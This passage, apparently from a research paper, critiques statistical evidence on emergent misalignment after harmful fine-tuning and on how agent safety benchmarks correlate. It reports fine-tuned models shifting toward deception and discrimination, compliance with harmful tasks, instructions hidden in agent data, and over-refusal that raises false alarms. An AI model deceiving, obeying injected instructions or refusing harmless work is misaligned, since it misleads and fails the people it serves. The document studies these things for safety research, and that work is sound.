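The 77.5% figure is weaker evidence about fine-tuning conditions than it appears. Before the analysis, the researchers subtracted each dataset's average shift, which left only the differences between models trained on the same data. The eight models also ranked in similar orders whichever dataset they were trained on, with a mean correlation of 0.80. The first component may therefore mostly measure how strongly each base model responds to harmful training. Comparing several datasets on one base model requires the average differences between datasets, which the subtraction removed.

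Fine-tuned models with the same misaligned rate can still differ widely on specific behaviours. Training on insecure code and training on wrong maths answers both produced a misaligned rate of zero on the eight questions from Betley and colleagues, yet the code data shifted discrimination by 0.18 and the maths data shifted deception by 0.31. Across all 104 combinations, the rate on those questions correlated at 0.84 with the average shift, so it is a good guide to overall change. But among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same rate, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The first component captured deception and CBRN least well.

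Safety benchmarks agree much less among released models. Wang and colleagues found that R-Judge, InjecAgent (which tests resistance to instructions hidden in an agent's data) and AgentHarm (which tests compliance with harmful tasks) ranked the same 18 models differently. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22, and parallel analysis kept no factors. Gringras likewise found that a model's safety on one benchmark poorly predicted its safety on another. These models come from different developers with different safety training, so fine-tuning a single model on harmful data could still change its scores on several safety benchmarks together.

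Scores on benchmarks that test nearly the same behaviour can remain correlated after adjustment for capability. After that adjustment, AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of harmful compliance, although the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

When few models are compared, an apparent trade-off between safety scores can be as misleading as a shared axis. In an early set of seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between resisting harmful tasks and correctly recognising harmless records, which suggested that models that refused more also raised more false alarms. With 18 models the correlation was +0.02, and a quarter of random sets of seven drawn from those 18 had a positive or negative correlation of at least 0.5 in size.

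Researchers could run a better test for fine-tuned models on EMERGE's existing results by subtracting each base model's average shift instead of each dataset's, then checking whether the remaining differences between datasets still lie along one axis.
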